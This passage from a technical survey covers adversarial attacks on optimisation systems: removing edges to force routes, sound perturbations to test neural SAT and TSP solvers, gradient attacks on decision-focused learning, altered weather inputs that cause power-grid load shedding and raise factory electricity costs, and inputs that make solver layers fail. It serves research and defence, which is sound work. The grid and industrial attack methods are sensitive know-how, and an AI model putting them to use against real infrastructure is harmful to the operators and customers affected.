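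*GRASP* (Shafi, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used machine learning to speed up PATHATTACK. It trained a graph neural network to predict which nodes matter for a given target route, kept the nodes in the top 5% of the network's scores and ran PATHATTACK on that part of the graph. If the target still isn't the shortest route, GRASP keeps the cuts it has made, lowers the threshold and tries again on a larger part. A poor prediction therefore slows the attack but doesn't stop it from succeeding. GRASP was typically about twice as fast as PATHATTACK, and up to ten times as fast on grids, while removing a similar number of edges. It was slower on the Chilean power grid, which has only 347 nodes. Each average comes from 15 test cases.

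In all these experiments the attacker knows the exact edge lengths. When a network predicts them, the attacker has to estimate its predictions, and an error could leave a shorter competing route in the graph. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the reasoning behind the decision radius shows that the attack is sure to work once the target route is shorter than every remaining competing route, in estimated length, by more than ε times the number of edges on which the two differ. The attacker may have to remove more edges to get that margin.

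### Publishing altered distances as a defence

The same group proposed a defense in which the operator changes the edge lengths that users see. *Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2023) models it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The defender first publishes a length for every edge. The attacker then finds the lowest-cost set of edges whose removal would make the target path the shortest by the published lengths, and removes them only if the cost fits a budget. The defender knows the attacker's algorithm but has only probabilities for the target path and the budget.

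In the small network above, the defender can publish a length of 6 for s–c, whose true length is 4. The target then appears to have length 9, which ties it with two more routes, s–b–c–t and s–b–a–t. The smallest attack now removes three edges (b–t, a–t and b–c) instead of two. Without an attack, people travelling from s to t are unaffected because they still take s–b–t. But someone going from s to c sees the direct road listed as 6 instead of 4, tied with the route through b, whose true length is 6.

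To account for these side effects, the defender's loss adds up the average distance that users actually travel, a penalty for the difference between published and true distances, and the expected harm from a successful attack. Finding the best lengths is NP-hard in the version of the game where the defender puts stopping the attack before everything else, so Miller and colleagues use a greedy algorithm called PATHDEFENSE. At each step, it considers the smallest length increases that give some target a new competitor, as the change to s–c does here, and keeps the one that makes an attack least likely.

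Tests of the defence covered synthetic networks with 250 nodes and four real ones: airports in the United States, metro stops in the United Kingdom, contacts among people at a conference, and internet routing. The probability of an attack typically fell below one in a million, and the cost to users rose by less than 5% in over 87% of cases. The defence worked less well on the metro network, where the penalty for wrong distances rose sharply after about 100 steps. That network is nearly a tree, so travellers often can't avoid the altered edges.

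These results depend on favourable assumptions. The experiments had between one and eight possible targets, and the defender knew the list. The attacker's budget was random, and its average equalled the average number of edges the attack removes. Doubling that average slowed PATHDEFENSE but led to a similar final cost. The algorithm has no performance guarantee, and it can work only if users believe the published distances. A navigation service would get less protection if its drivers had other maps or knew the roads. *Discounted Cuts* (Drange, Fomin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the opposite order of play, where the attacker first removes up to k edges from a flow network and the defender then reroutes what is left.

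### Testing a solver that can be wrong

An edit can worsen a heuristic or neural solver's answer without exposing a flaw in the solver. If a delivery tour becomes 10% longer after an edit, the edit may have made every possible tour longer, or the solver may have missed a good tour that still exists. Average sensitivity, which counts how much of the answer changes, doesn't distinguish the two. Keeping the edit small, as attackers on image classifiers do, isn't enough either, because altering one constraint can completely change the right answer.

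In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) allow only edits after which they still know the right answer, which they call sound. They also require that the new answer can be worked out from the old one without running an exact solver again.

Their main example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which contains literals (variables or their negations). A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. Take the formula

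(v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃).

The formula is satisfied when v₁ and v₃ are true and v₂ is false. An attacker who knows this assignment can add or delete any literals and keep the formula satisfiable, provided that every clause keeps at least one literal that the assignment makes true. In the first clause, only v₁ is true, so it has to stay, but v₂ and "not v₃" can be deleted.

In an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker can instead delete literals freely as long as no clause ends up empty, because deleting a literal only makes its clause harder to satisfy. The attacker can also add or rewrite clauses if a group of clauses that already contradict one another stays untouched.

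For the travelling-salesman problem, Geisler and colleagues add new cities. Let P and Q be neighbours on the best tour and let Z be the new city. The detour through Z adds

d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

to the tour. If every other pair of cities would give a longer detour, the new best tour is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. The proof is short. Removing Z from any tour of the enlarged problem leaves a tour of the original cities, which can't be shorter than the old best one, and putting Z back adds at least the smallest detour. For four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the best tour has length 4. A fifth city placed 0.1 outside the middle of one side raises it to about 4.02, and the attacker knows this without solving anything.

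*A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), presents ROCO, a framework that tests solvers without needing to know the best solution. ROCO allows only edits that can't make the optimum worse. The attacker may lower some costs or loosen a constraint, for example by deleting the rule that one job must finish before another starts. Either way, the original best solution is still allowed and costs no more than before. The attack succeeds if the solver returns a higher-cost solution than it did for the original problem.

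Write f and f′ for the cost of the solver's solution before and after the edit, and o and o′ for the cost of the best solution. The solver's error is f − o before and f′ − o′ after, so it grows by

(f′ − f) + (o − o′) ≥ f′ − f

because o′ is no larger than o. If a solver returns a tour of length 105, and then one of 110 after the attacker has shortened a road, its error has grown by at least 5. Nobody needs to know that the best tour was, say, 100.

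The ROCO test can miss failures, so its numbers can understate a solver's weakness. A solver that returns 100 before and after an edit passes, even if the edit lowered the optimum from 100 to 80. Geisler and colleagues would catch that error because they know the exact answer, but they have to start from a solved instance and find sound edits for each kind of problem. ROCO's rule suits a wider range of problems.

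### How much damage small edits do

Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT, a graph neural network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. Their white-box attack lets each literal be partly present in a clause, follows the network's gradient to find the most harmful changes, and turns the result back into a formula with whole literals. On satisfiable formulas, changing 0.2% of the literals lowered accuracy to below 50%, and changing 5% lowered it to below 20%. Random changes over the same range of sizes had almost no effect.

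Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and accuracy on them barely fell below 50% even on larger problems. Geisler and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that no attacker can make a network find a solution where none exists. NeuroSAT seems to answer "satisfiable" only when it has found a satisfying assignment, so the attack mostly prevents it from finding one.

The damage to neural solvers for the travelling-salesman problem varied more. One network decides whether a tour below a given length exists, for problems with 20 to 40 cities. When such a tour did exist, adding five cities made the network answer wrongly in most cases. Another network, ConvTSP, builds the tour. With five cities added to 20, its tours were on average more than 2% longer than the shortest possible. That loss is modest for the size of the edit, but it removes most of the network's advantage over a classic heuristic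 that inserts the farthest city first, which comes within 2.3% of the shortest tour on unaltered problems.

Lu and colleagues study a black-box attacker that sees only the solutions the solver returns and their objective values. It can change at most K edges of the graph that describes the problem. They compare random search, a search that keeps the few best partial attacks at each step, simulated annealing, and a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose the next edge. They used these methods to attack 14 combinations of solver and problem, covering job scheduling, a travelling-salesman problem in which distances can depend on the direction of travel, and two versions of maximum coverage, where the solver picks a limited number of sets to cover as much as possible.

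Their most striking result concerns Gurobi, the commercial solver that Vlastelica and colleagues used in their optimisation layer. Under a fixed time limit, Gurobi's solutions became more than 20% worse on instances that the attack found. This is a worst result across the tests and doesn't describe a typical instance. Gurobi is an exact solver, so with enough time it would find the best solution and prove it optimal. If it runs out of time first, it returns the best solution it has found so far, as a heuristic would. Many systems in use can't wait for a proof, so whether a solver is exact in practice depends on its time limit.

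### Training on the altered problems

Training image classifiers on attacked examples often lowers their accuracy on ordinary ones. Geisler and colleagues argue that sound edits need not cause this trade-off, because every altered problem comes with its correct answer, and a sufficiently powerful network could get both the original and the altered problems right. They show that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

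To test the idea, they trained NeuroSAT for another 10 epochs (passes through the training data) after the usual 60, with 5% of the problems altered. For satisfiable formulas, they limited the changes to 1% of the literals because stronger attacks harmed the training. For comparison, they trained another network normally on 10% more data. These are the accuracies on new problems, with formulas of two sizes:

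| Test problems | Normal training | 10% more data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, unaltered | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables, unaltered | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |

Adversarial training helped in every row and more data didn't, so the gain came from the kind of training examples rather than their number. But the gain was small. On the larger problems, the adversarially trained network was still right less than 50% of the time under attack, which is worse than guessing, since half of the formulas are satisfiable. On SATLIB, an outside collection of test formulas, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.7%, though results varied enough between training runs that the drop may be due to chance.

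*Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (2024) extends adversarial training to an ensemble of neural routing solvers. One of the attacks it considers is ROCO, which other researchers had already used against the neural solver MatNet. ROCO's attacker is a trained network that learns from the solver's answers rather than its gradient, so every update to the solver makes the attacker slightly out of date. Retraining the attacker after each update would take too much computation, so the method retrains it only after a set number of epochs. Between those points, the solvers train against an attack aimed at an earlier version of themselves. A fair test of the finished ensemble therefore needs an attacker newly trained against it. In 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues were still combining a search for hard instances with robust training.

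An operator can also catch some of these failures without any training. After an edit that ROCO allows, the old solution remains valid and is at least as good as before, so an operator who has kept it can compare it with the new one and use the better of the two. An attacker can avoid this check by submitting only the altered problem. Even then, a different solver or a longer time limit may find a better solution. Neither helps against PATHATTACK, because any exact solver would return the same route for the altered graph. To detect that attack, the operator has to check whether the missing roads are really closed.

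## Altered inputs that lead to costly decisions

An attacker who can't edit the graph or the costs may still be able to alter the photograph, weather report or market data from which a network predicts the costs. Such an evasion attack can change the costs only through the network's predictions, so it should do less damage than one that edits the problem directly, though only experiments can show how much less.

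In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) compared ten decision-focused methods and a two-stage model under attack on three tasks, and described this as the first such comparison. In the knapsack task, a linear model uses eight features, such as the weather and expected demand, to predict the value of each of the 48 half-hours of a day in the Irish electricity market. A solver then picks the most valuable set of half-hours whose weights fit within a capacity of 60 or 120, out of a total weight of 240. In the portfolio task, a linear model predicts the returns of synthetic assets, and a solver divides a budget among them within a risk limit. The Warcraft task is to find the shortest path on maps of 12 by 12 and 24 by 24 cells, with a convolutional network as the predictor. Farhat left two of the ten methods out of this task because they were too slow to train on the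 images.

### One step along the gradient

Both of Farhat's attacks use the fast gradient sign method, which comes from research on image classifiers. The attacker computes how an error J changes with each entry of the input z, then moves every entry by the same amount ε in the direction that raises J:

altered input = z + ε · sign(∇J)

Farhat set ε to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15. J is the ordinary error between predicted and true costs in the prediction-focused attack, and the regret in the decision-focused attack. The regret has no usable gradient, so Farhat used the surrogate that each method was trained with.

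The two attacks can push the costs in different directions. Suppose there are two routes with two edges each, and the model slightly overestimates all four costs. In the prediction-focused attack, the attacker tries to raise all four further, but if they rise equally, the solver still picks the same route. In the decision-focused attack, the attacker tries to raise the costs on the better route and lower those on the other, which is the quickest way to reverse the routes' ranking.

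Farhat used four error measures, two for the predicted costs and two for the decision:

| | Distance from the truth | Change caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted costs | Prediction error | Fooling error |
| Decision | Relative regret | Fooling relative regret |

Relative regret is the regret divided by the true cost of the best decision. For example, taking a route that costs 8 when the best costs 6 gives a relative regret of 33%. The fooling measures use the absolute size of the change, so an altered input that improves a decision also counts as a deviation.

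### Results on the three tasks

The knapsack models differed most. With a capacity of 120, the most robust decisions came from the two-stage model, the quadratic-term method of *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, blackbox differentiation, and implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), a related method that adds noise. With a capacity of 60, only blackbox differentiation and IMLE remained among the most robust. The model trained with the SPO+ loss withstood the prediction-focused attack at both capacities but did badly under the decision-focused one.

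Farhat also found that, on this task, the models with the lowest regret beforehand lost the least under the prediction-focused attack and those with the highest regret lost the most, while the decision-focused attack reversed this order. Farhat's explanation is that a model with low regret has learned which differences in value matter to the decision, so general prediction errors do it little harm, but the decision-focused attack can exploit what it has learned. A model that never learned where the good decisions lie gives such an attack little guidance.

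Neither attack changed decision quality much on the portfolio task. Farhat measured plain regret there because relative regret is undefined when the best choice is to invest nothing. The Warcraft models were also fairly robust to both attacks, and SPO+, IMLE and blackbox differentiation kept the best routes. MAP, which trains the predictor to score the best solution above others stored in memory, was affected most. Most of these results are graphs of averages over ten trials, so they support rankings better than exact comparisons.

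The models whose predictions changed least under attack often did not make the most stable decisions. On Warcraft, the predictions of MAP and the Fenchel–Young method changed least, yet MAP's routes worsened most. A difference in scale could explain this, since smaller predicted costs change less under the same attack but also leave smaller differences in cost between routes.

### Do accurate predictions protect the decision?

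Farhat hypothesizes that a model that finds the best decision is robust if its predictions are close to the true costs and fragile if they are wrong. On the knapsack task, all the models had large prediction errors, and attacks could make the decisions much worse. On the other two tasks, the errors were small and the decisions held up under attack. MAP also fits the pattern, since it had the largest prediction error on Warcraft.

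One direction of the hypothesis follows from the regret bound, because regret must be small if the predictions are accurate and an attack can move them only slightly. But inaccurate predictions are not necessarily easy to attack. A model that predicts twice the true value of every cost has a large prediction error but is exactly as hard to attack as a perfect model.

The comparison between tasks is also weaker than it looks, because Farhat measured prediction error in each task's own units. The portfolio returns are centred near 0.1, while the knapsack values are electricity prices multiplied by weights of 3, 5 or 7, so errors on the portfolio task would be far smaller even if its model were no better. The tasks also differ in their predictors, constraints and input scale, any of which could explain the difference in robustness.

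Later work on a related problem gives the hypothesis some support. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) study a traveller who predicts the edge costs of a network and an opponent who adds delays to a few edges. The traveller sees the delays and adds them to the predictions. Suppose path 2 really costs 4 less than path 1, but the model predicts a difference of only 2.4. The traveller still chooses the right path, so the regret is zero and training on regret does not correct the prediction error. If the opponent then delays path 2 by 3, path 2 still costs 1 less, but the traveller estimates that path 1 costs 0.6 less and takes the wrong path.

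On a 5-by-5 grid where the true costs were too complex for a linear model, ordinary decision-focused training led to an average relative regret about 13 percentage points higher than two-stage training after the opponent acted. On a map of the roads of Anaheim, California, two-stage training did better with moderately complex costs, but with more complex ones the decision-focused model's regret was about 100 percentage points lower, even after the opponent acted. Each comparison averages only five simulations. These experiments show that a model can have zero regret while predicting wrong costs that later do harm, but also that training for accuracy isn't always safer. They don't test altered inputs, because the opponent changes the costs directly and openly.

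### Inputs that the attack may have left unchanged

The decision-focused attack could make a model look robust when it isn't. Surrogate gradients were designed for training, where a correct decision often needs no correction, so the surrogate can be exactly zero on an input that already leads to a correct decision. The attack uses the sign of this gradient, which is then also zero, so it returns the original input.

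When the loss is the regret, blackbox differentiation gives a zero gradient whenever the solver already picks the truly best solution, apart from ties. The method compares the solver's answers at ĉ and at ĉ + λg, where g is the vector of true costs c. The cost vectors for which a given solution is best form a convex cone, so a solution that is best under both ĉ and c is also best under ĉ + λc. Both calls therefore return the same solution, and the gradient is zero however large λ is.

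In the two-route example from the first section, the true totals are 6 for the route through a and 8 for the route through b. Suppose a model predicts 4.75 for a→t and 4.25 for b→t and gets the other two edges right, so the predicted totals are 6.75 and 7.25. The solver picks the right route, but the decision radius is only 0.125, so a small change in the predicted costs would be enough to switch the route. In blackbox differentiation, the second call compares 6.75 + 6λ with 7.25 + 8λ and always returns the route through a, so the attack does nothing.

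SPO+ does better here. It solves the problem again with the costs 2ĉ − c, which give totals of 7.5 for a and 6.5 for b, so the solver returns b. The resulting slope is +2 on the edges through a and −2 on those through b, which is the direction an attacker needs. But SPO+ can also fail to give a direction, because its slope is zero if the predicted gap to every rival is more than half the true gap.

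This could explain part of the knapsack ranking, because the attack may have worked on the SPO+ model but done almost nothing to the blackbox differentiation and IMLE models. The effect could be even larger on Warcraft. If Farhat's network for blackbox differentiation found the best route as often as Vlastelica and colleagues' networks did, the decision-focused attack left about 95% of its images unaltered. The same flaw would tend to produce the pattern in Farhat's hypothesis, since the SPO+ gradient vanishes when predictions are close to the true costs. The published averages don't separate altered inputs from unaltered ones, so they can't show whether the flaw had these effects.

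The Warcraft routes were also robust to the prediction-focused attack, which doesn't use surrogates, so their robustness probably isn't just an artefact of using them. But that attack pushes each predicted cost further in the direction it is already wrong in. For an accurate network, those directions depend on the small errors it happens to make and may have little to do with the choice of route.

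The two-stage model had an easier test than the others. Farhat attacked it only through its prediction error, reasoning that it has no surrogate decision loss of its own. But an attacker can compute SPO+ for any predictor, given the true costs and a solver. Until someone runs that attack, the two-stage model's good result on the larger knapsack can't be compared with the other models' results.

### What a stronger test would use

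The simplest improvement is to take more than one step. Projected gradient descent takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, clips every entry to within ε of its original value, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) uses this method against forecasting networks. Recomputing the gradient matters for the Warcraft network, whose gradient changes as the image changes. It matters less for a linear predictor. If an item's predicted value is 3z₁ − 2z₂ and ε is 0.1, a single step of size ε moves it by 0.5, the most the limit allows.

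More steps don't help if the gradient is zero at the start. For that, the attacker can avoid the solver's gradient altogether. Let x be the present solution and y a rival with higher true cost. The predicted gap

m(z)·(y − x)

changes smoothly with the input, so ordinary gradients through the network are enough to shrink it. Once the gap is negative, the solver no longer prefers x. The attacker can find promising rivals with the solver call that tests the decision radius, try several, and keep whichever altered input leads to the greatest regret. This attack works in the same way on every model, including a two-stage one.

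A convincing benchmark would run several such attacks on each model and record the worst outcome for each input. It would also test each model on inputs altered to fool the others. If a model resists attacks based on its own surrogate but fails on these inputs, its gradient is misleading. Random changes of the same size would give a baseline. Heinrich and colleagues used such a baseline, drawing the noise repeatedly and keeping the most harmful draw.

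No such test of Farhat's set of methods seems to have appeared by October 2026. Recent papers on decision-focused training more often add random noise. For example, *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) proposes a new way to compute the gradient of the regret. It tests the method on shortest paths and knapsacks with noise of up to 10%, 30% or 50% in the costs. On shortest paths, the method matched or beat its competitors at every level of complexity. But random noise is rarely in the most damaging direction, as Geisler and colleagues' attack on NeuroSAT showed.

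A stronger test should also account for what the attacker knows. Farhat assumes full access to the weights, which few outsiders have. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) studies attackers who reconstruct a predictor from the decisions it leads to, choosing inputs near the points where the decision changes. An attacker with a good enough copy could use its gradients to alter inputs, then use those inputs on the original. The paper's defence perturbs decisions near those points, which made the copies less accurate in its experiments, at the numbers of queries tested.

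### Load forecasts and power-station schedules

A power company forecasts the next day's electricity demand, then solves a unit-commitment problem to decide which power stations to run. The forecast depends on the expected temperature, which often comes from an outside weather service. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) simulated an attacker who changes only those temperatures and doesn't know the forecasting model's weights or anything about the power stations.

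Two black-box attacks on demand forecasts work by altering the temperature inputs. One trains a substitute model on historical data and attacks the substitute. The other queries the real model, raising and lowering one temperature at a time to estimate the gradient. On Swiss demand data, three types of neural network had an average error of 1.5% to 1.7% with the true inputs. When the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (about 2.2°C), the error rose to between 9% and 13%. The query attack did slightly better than the substitute attack, and about as well as a white-box attack. The substitute was trained on the same data as the target, which a real attacker might not have.

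Chen and colleagues then fed the forecasts to a simplified system of seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts and no network limits. Raising the forecast makes the operator start unneeded generators. On some days, this added four to five times the cost of a normal hour of operation, which was about $72,000. The increase was around a fifth of a normal day's cost, which is about $1.7 million at that hourly rate.

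Lowering the forecast did more serious harm. Over ten weeks of simulated operation, the query attack forced the operator to cut off some customers on 31% of days, and the substitute attack on 27%. On 86% and 90% of days, respectively, the running generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow the real demand. Chen and colleagues don't give comparable figures for unaltered forecasts, so some of these failures might have occurred anyway. The attacks are still a plausible cause of many of them, because the altered temperatures could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts, while the system kept a reserve of 3% of the forecast, or roughly 200 to 300 megawatts.

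A crude attack is enough in generator scheduling because the demand forecast enters the solver's constraints. The generators must supply the whole forecast, so pushing every hour's forecast in the same direction changes the schedule. In a shortest-path or assignment problem, the predictions enter only the objective, so the attacker has to change how the solutions rank. The decision radius doesn't protect a system whose predictions enter the constraints, because even an unchanged decision can be impossible to carry out.

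In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated a local grid's recovery from a blackout, with a mixed-integer solver using demand forecasts to decide when to reconnect each part. Their attack takes repeated gradient steps but alters only the few weather entries with the largest gradients. With eight entries altered, the solver reconnected the grid in the same order as before, but three of the four sections failed at some stage when they checked the plan against the real demand. In one section, the plan assumed 2,822 kilowatts and the actual demand was 2,844, a difference of 22 kilowatts that the local generators could not absorb.

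Four altered entries were enough to leave 81% of the demand in one section without power, but another section lost only 1% and a third lost none. The choice of entries mattered more than their number. An ordinary projected-gradient attack that altered 72 entries caused similar losses in two sections but failed in one where eight well-chosen entries succeeded. An attack free to alter every entry could always make the same changes as the sparse attack, so the result reflects the limits set on the comparison attack rather than a general advantage of altering fewer inputs.

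### Price forecasts and factory schedules

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) study factories that save money by using more electricity when it is cheap. A convolutional network forecasts the next day's 24 hourly German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power and from the previous day's prices. A solver then plans production within limits on storage and on how fast the plant can change its output. The predicted prices appear only in the objective, so an attack can make the plan more expensive but not infeasible.

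Kortmann and Cramer assume that the attacker knows the network's weights, and they take ten gradient steps per attack. Their untargeted attack is designed to move the forecast as far as possible from its original values. They measure the distance from the original forecast plus a little random noise, because without the noise the distance and its gradient would both start at zero and the steps would never change the input. The decision-focused attack fails in much the same way when the decision is correct.

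The mirror attack instead tries to turn the day's prices upside down. If μ is the day's average predicted price and y the prediction for one hour, the target for that hour is

μ − 3(y − μ)

The attacker wants the factory to buy electricity when it is actually expensive. If the predicted prices are 40 and 60, around an average of 50, the attacker's target predictions are 80 and 20.

The untargeted attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large, but the mirror attack cost the factories much more. The untargeted attack often shifts the whole day's forecast prices up or down. If a plant must use a fixed amount of electricity each day, this changes the forecast cost of every possible schedule by the same amount, so the plant's best schedule stays the same. The mirror attack changes which hours look cheap, so it can change which schedule the plant chooses.

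The attack rate, which limits the change to each input, ran from 0 to 0.5, where 1 is about one standard deviation. To judge stealth, Kortmann and Cramer plotted the altered inputs for 29 November 2024 and decided that a person would easily notice changes above 0.1. That limit rests on looking at one day's graphs, and an automatic detector might be stricter or more lenient. These are their results for the mirror attack on four simulated electrolysis plants in November 2024, with the share of the savings that each plant kept worked out from the rounded amounts:

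| Product | Monthly saving without attack | Extra cost at 0.1 | Saving kept | Extra cost at 0.5 | Saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | 96% | €60,400 | 25% |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | 93% | €8,000 | 11% |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | 94% | €401,500 | −32% |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | 95% | €785,500 | 12% |

At the stealth limit, every plant kept more than 90% of its savings. The hydrogen plant paid an extra €40,900 a month, a substantial loss but only about 0.6% of its electricity bill. At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have been better off running at a constant rate.

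The November results may overstate the danger. Kortmann and Cramer repeated the mirror attack for each month of 2024 on a generic flexible plant. Even at the highest attack rate, the plant still saved money in summer, but its winter savings fell to around zero. Summer prices were hard to invert because they follow the sun so closely.

In other respects, the study may underestimate what an attacker could do. The mirror target does not account for a plant's storage or how fast it can change its output, so a different pattern of false prices might cost the plant more. Kortmann and Cramer also removed physically impossible values, such as solar power at night, after computing the attack. In some cases this erased much of the untargeted attack's effect. An attacker who built those limits into the search could have used its steps on changes that would not be removed. The 90% figure therefore applies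 only to the attacks Kortmann and Cramer tried, and they expect better-designed ones to do more harm.

The results agree with Farhat's that the attack causing the larger prediction error doesn't necessarily lead to the worse decisions. On the larger knapsack, an attack on the SPO+ model's regret changed its decisions, but an attack on its predictions did not. Kortmann and Cramer found a similar difference in a model trained only for accuracy, a kind that Farhat never tested with a decision-focused attack. The two-stage model would therefore probably not have kept its place in the knapsack ranking if that attack had been included.

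The robustness of such systems depends heavily on the network that makes the predictions, so neither study supports a general estimate. Heinrich and colleagues attacked two wind-power forecasters and scored their robustness from 0 to 1. A recurrent network that forecast single wind farms from series of wind speeds scored above 0.78 under every attack, while a convolutional network that forecast the whole of Germany from weather maps scored below 0.10.

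## Inputs that make the solver fail

An attacker can also look for inputs on which the solver returns no usable output. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) developed such an attack in *Beyond NaN*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2023. To their knowledge, nobody had exploited this weakness of optimisation layers before.

Their layer solves a quadratic program, in which x can take fractional values:

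minimise xᵀQx + p·x, subject to Ax = b and Gx ≤ h

The network computes some of these numbers from the input, and the designer fixes the rest. The attack works on A, the matrix in the equations. If the network predicts a singular A, some equations repeat or contradict others. For example, x₁ + 3x₂ = 1 and 2x₁ + 6x₂ = 1 can't both hold, and a solver that eliminates x₁ then divides by zero. Computers mark undefined results as NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to later calculations that use it.

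The attacker knows the network's weights and may submit any valid input, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, even if it looks like noise. Wong and colleagues allow this because they think it is a problem if any valid input can make the solver fail. They also argue that engineers can't simply program a safe default for when a NaN appears, since the safest action for a car depends on the traffic around it.

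### Three searches for a singular matrix

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest is the distance to the nearest singular matrix, so it limits this attack much as the decision radius limits an attack on a route. Wong and colleagues tried three searches that all follow gradients through the network back to the input.

The crudest attack, AllZeroRowCol, takes the matrix predicted for an ordinary input and replaces its first row with zeros, or its first column if the matrix has more rows than columns. It then looks for an input that makes the network predict this altered matrix. ZeroSingularValue sets the smallest singular value to zero and rebuilds the matrix from its singular value decomposition. The result is the nearest singular matrix, so in theory it should be the easiest target to reach. ConditionGrad changes the input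 step by step to raise the logarithm of the condition number, without using a target matrix.

The crudest search worked best because computers round their numbers. In a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0.1, 0.3), the second row is a tenth of the first, so the matrix is singular in exact arithmetic. In double-precision arithmetic, however, 3 × 0.1 differs slightly from 0.3, and elimination leaves a remainder smaller than 10⁻¹⁶ instead of zero. With b = (1, 1), the equations have no solution, but the computer divides by the remainder and returns useless numbers larger than 10¹⁶ rather than a NaN.

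Wong and colleagues explain that ZeroSingularValue almost never produces a matrix with a singular value of exactly zero, because multiplying the parts back together introduces rounding errors. ConditionGrad usually stalls at a condition number that is high but still lets the solver finish. A row of zeros avoids both problems, since zero times any finite number is exactly zero.

Two simpler ideas failed on the Sudoku task described below. The first was to search for an input that produced a matrix of all zeros, but the search never found one. The second was to make the solver's output large enough to overflow, but the output stopped growing and the condition number levelled off at around 1,000. A large output doesn't require a badly conditioned matrix. If A is the identity matrix, the solution is b, which can be as large as the attacker likes while the condition number stays at 1.

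### Tests on synthetic data, Sudoku and traffic signs

In the synthetic task, the network receives 500 random numbers and must choose one of 50 bins. Wong and colleagues call this an assignment problem, though it doesn't pair two sets one to one. The network learns the equations, in which the matrix A is either 40 by 50 or 50 by 50.

The Sudoku task uses pictures of 4-by-4 Jigsaw Sudoku puzzles, in which the numbers must differ within irregular regions of four cells as well as within rows and columns. Colours mark the regions, and the network has to infer the equations from the picture. Wong and colleagues chose this variant because the constraints in ordinary Sudoku are the same for every puzzle, so an attack on a trained system would have no matrix to alter.

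In the speed-planning task, a simulated car chooses an acceleration and a target speed from its current speed, its distances to the destination and the car ahead, and a picture of a traffic sign. The network translates the sign into equations. For example, a stop sign sets the target speed to zero. The attacker can change only the picture. The car's physical limits are fixed in G and h.

These are the shares of attempts that produced a NaN:

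| Task | AllZeroRowCol | ZeroSingularValue | ConditionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 by 50 | 100% | 0.67% | 85.33% |
| Synthetic, 50 by 50 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100% | 6.67% | 53.33% |
| Speed planning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Sudoku and speed-planning figures come from only 30 images each. The ranking of the three searches also depends partly on the network. The speed-planning network in the table uses CeLU, a smooth activation function. When Wong and colleagues used the more common ReLU instead, all three searches could produce NaNs.

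The success rates also include attacks that people might notice. For some models, Wong and colleagues tuned the attack by hand to keep the altered image close to the original. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.2 on some Sudoku pictures and 0.32 on traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.2 is about 51 of the usual 256 brightness levels, which people would often notice.

### Raising the small singular values

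The defence adds a step between the network and the solver. It computes the singular values of A and compares the condition number with a chosen limit B. If the condition number is too high, the defence raises every singular value below σ_max/B to that level, where σ_max is the largest singular value, and rebuilds the matrix. (The pseudocode in the paper takes the minimum of the two numbers where the text requires the maximum. Anyone who copied it literally would shrink the large singular values and leave a zero at zero.)

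Let A′ be the repaired matrix and x′ the solution of A′x = b. Wong and colleagues prove two bounds:

‖A′ − A‖ ≤ σ_max/B

‖x* − x′‖ / ‖x′‖ ≤ κ(A)/B, for some solution x* of Ax = b

Here κ(A) is the condition number before the repair. The first bound implies that the matrix changes little if B is large. The second limits the error in the answer, but it can be very loose.

Take a small example with

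A = diag(1, 0.001), b = (1, 1), B = 100.

The equations are x₁ = 1 and 0.001x₂ = 1, so the correct answer is (1, 1000). The condition number is 1,000, ten times the limit. The defence raises the smaller singular value to 1/100 = 0.01, which changes the answer to x′ = (1, 100). The matrix has changed by only 0.009, within the first bound of 0.01, but x₂ is now a tenth of its correct value. The error is 900, about nine times the length of x′, which is within the second bound of ten times. Substituting x′ into the original second equation gives 0.1 instead of 1.

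When A is singular, κ(A) is infinite and the second bound places no limit on the error. The defence therefore replaces an undefined answer with a defined one that may be badly wrong, and the wrong answer may be harder for a downstream system to detect than the undefined one. Wong and colleagues suggest passing the error estimate to whatever uses the solution. An operator could also record the condition number before the repair and treat an unusually high value as a sign of attack.

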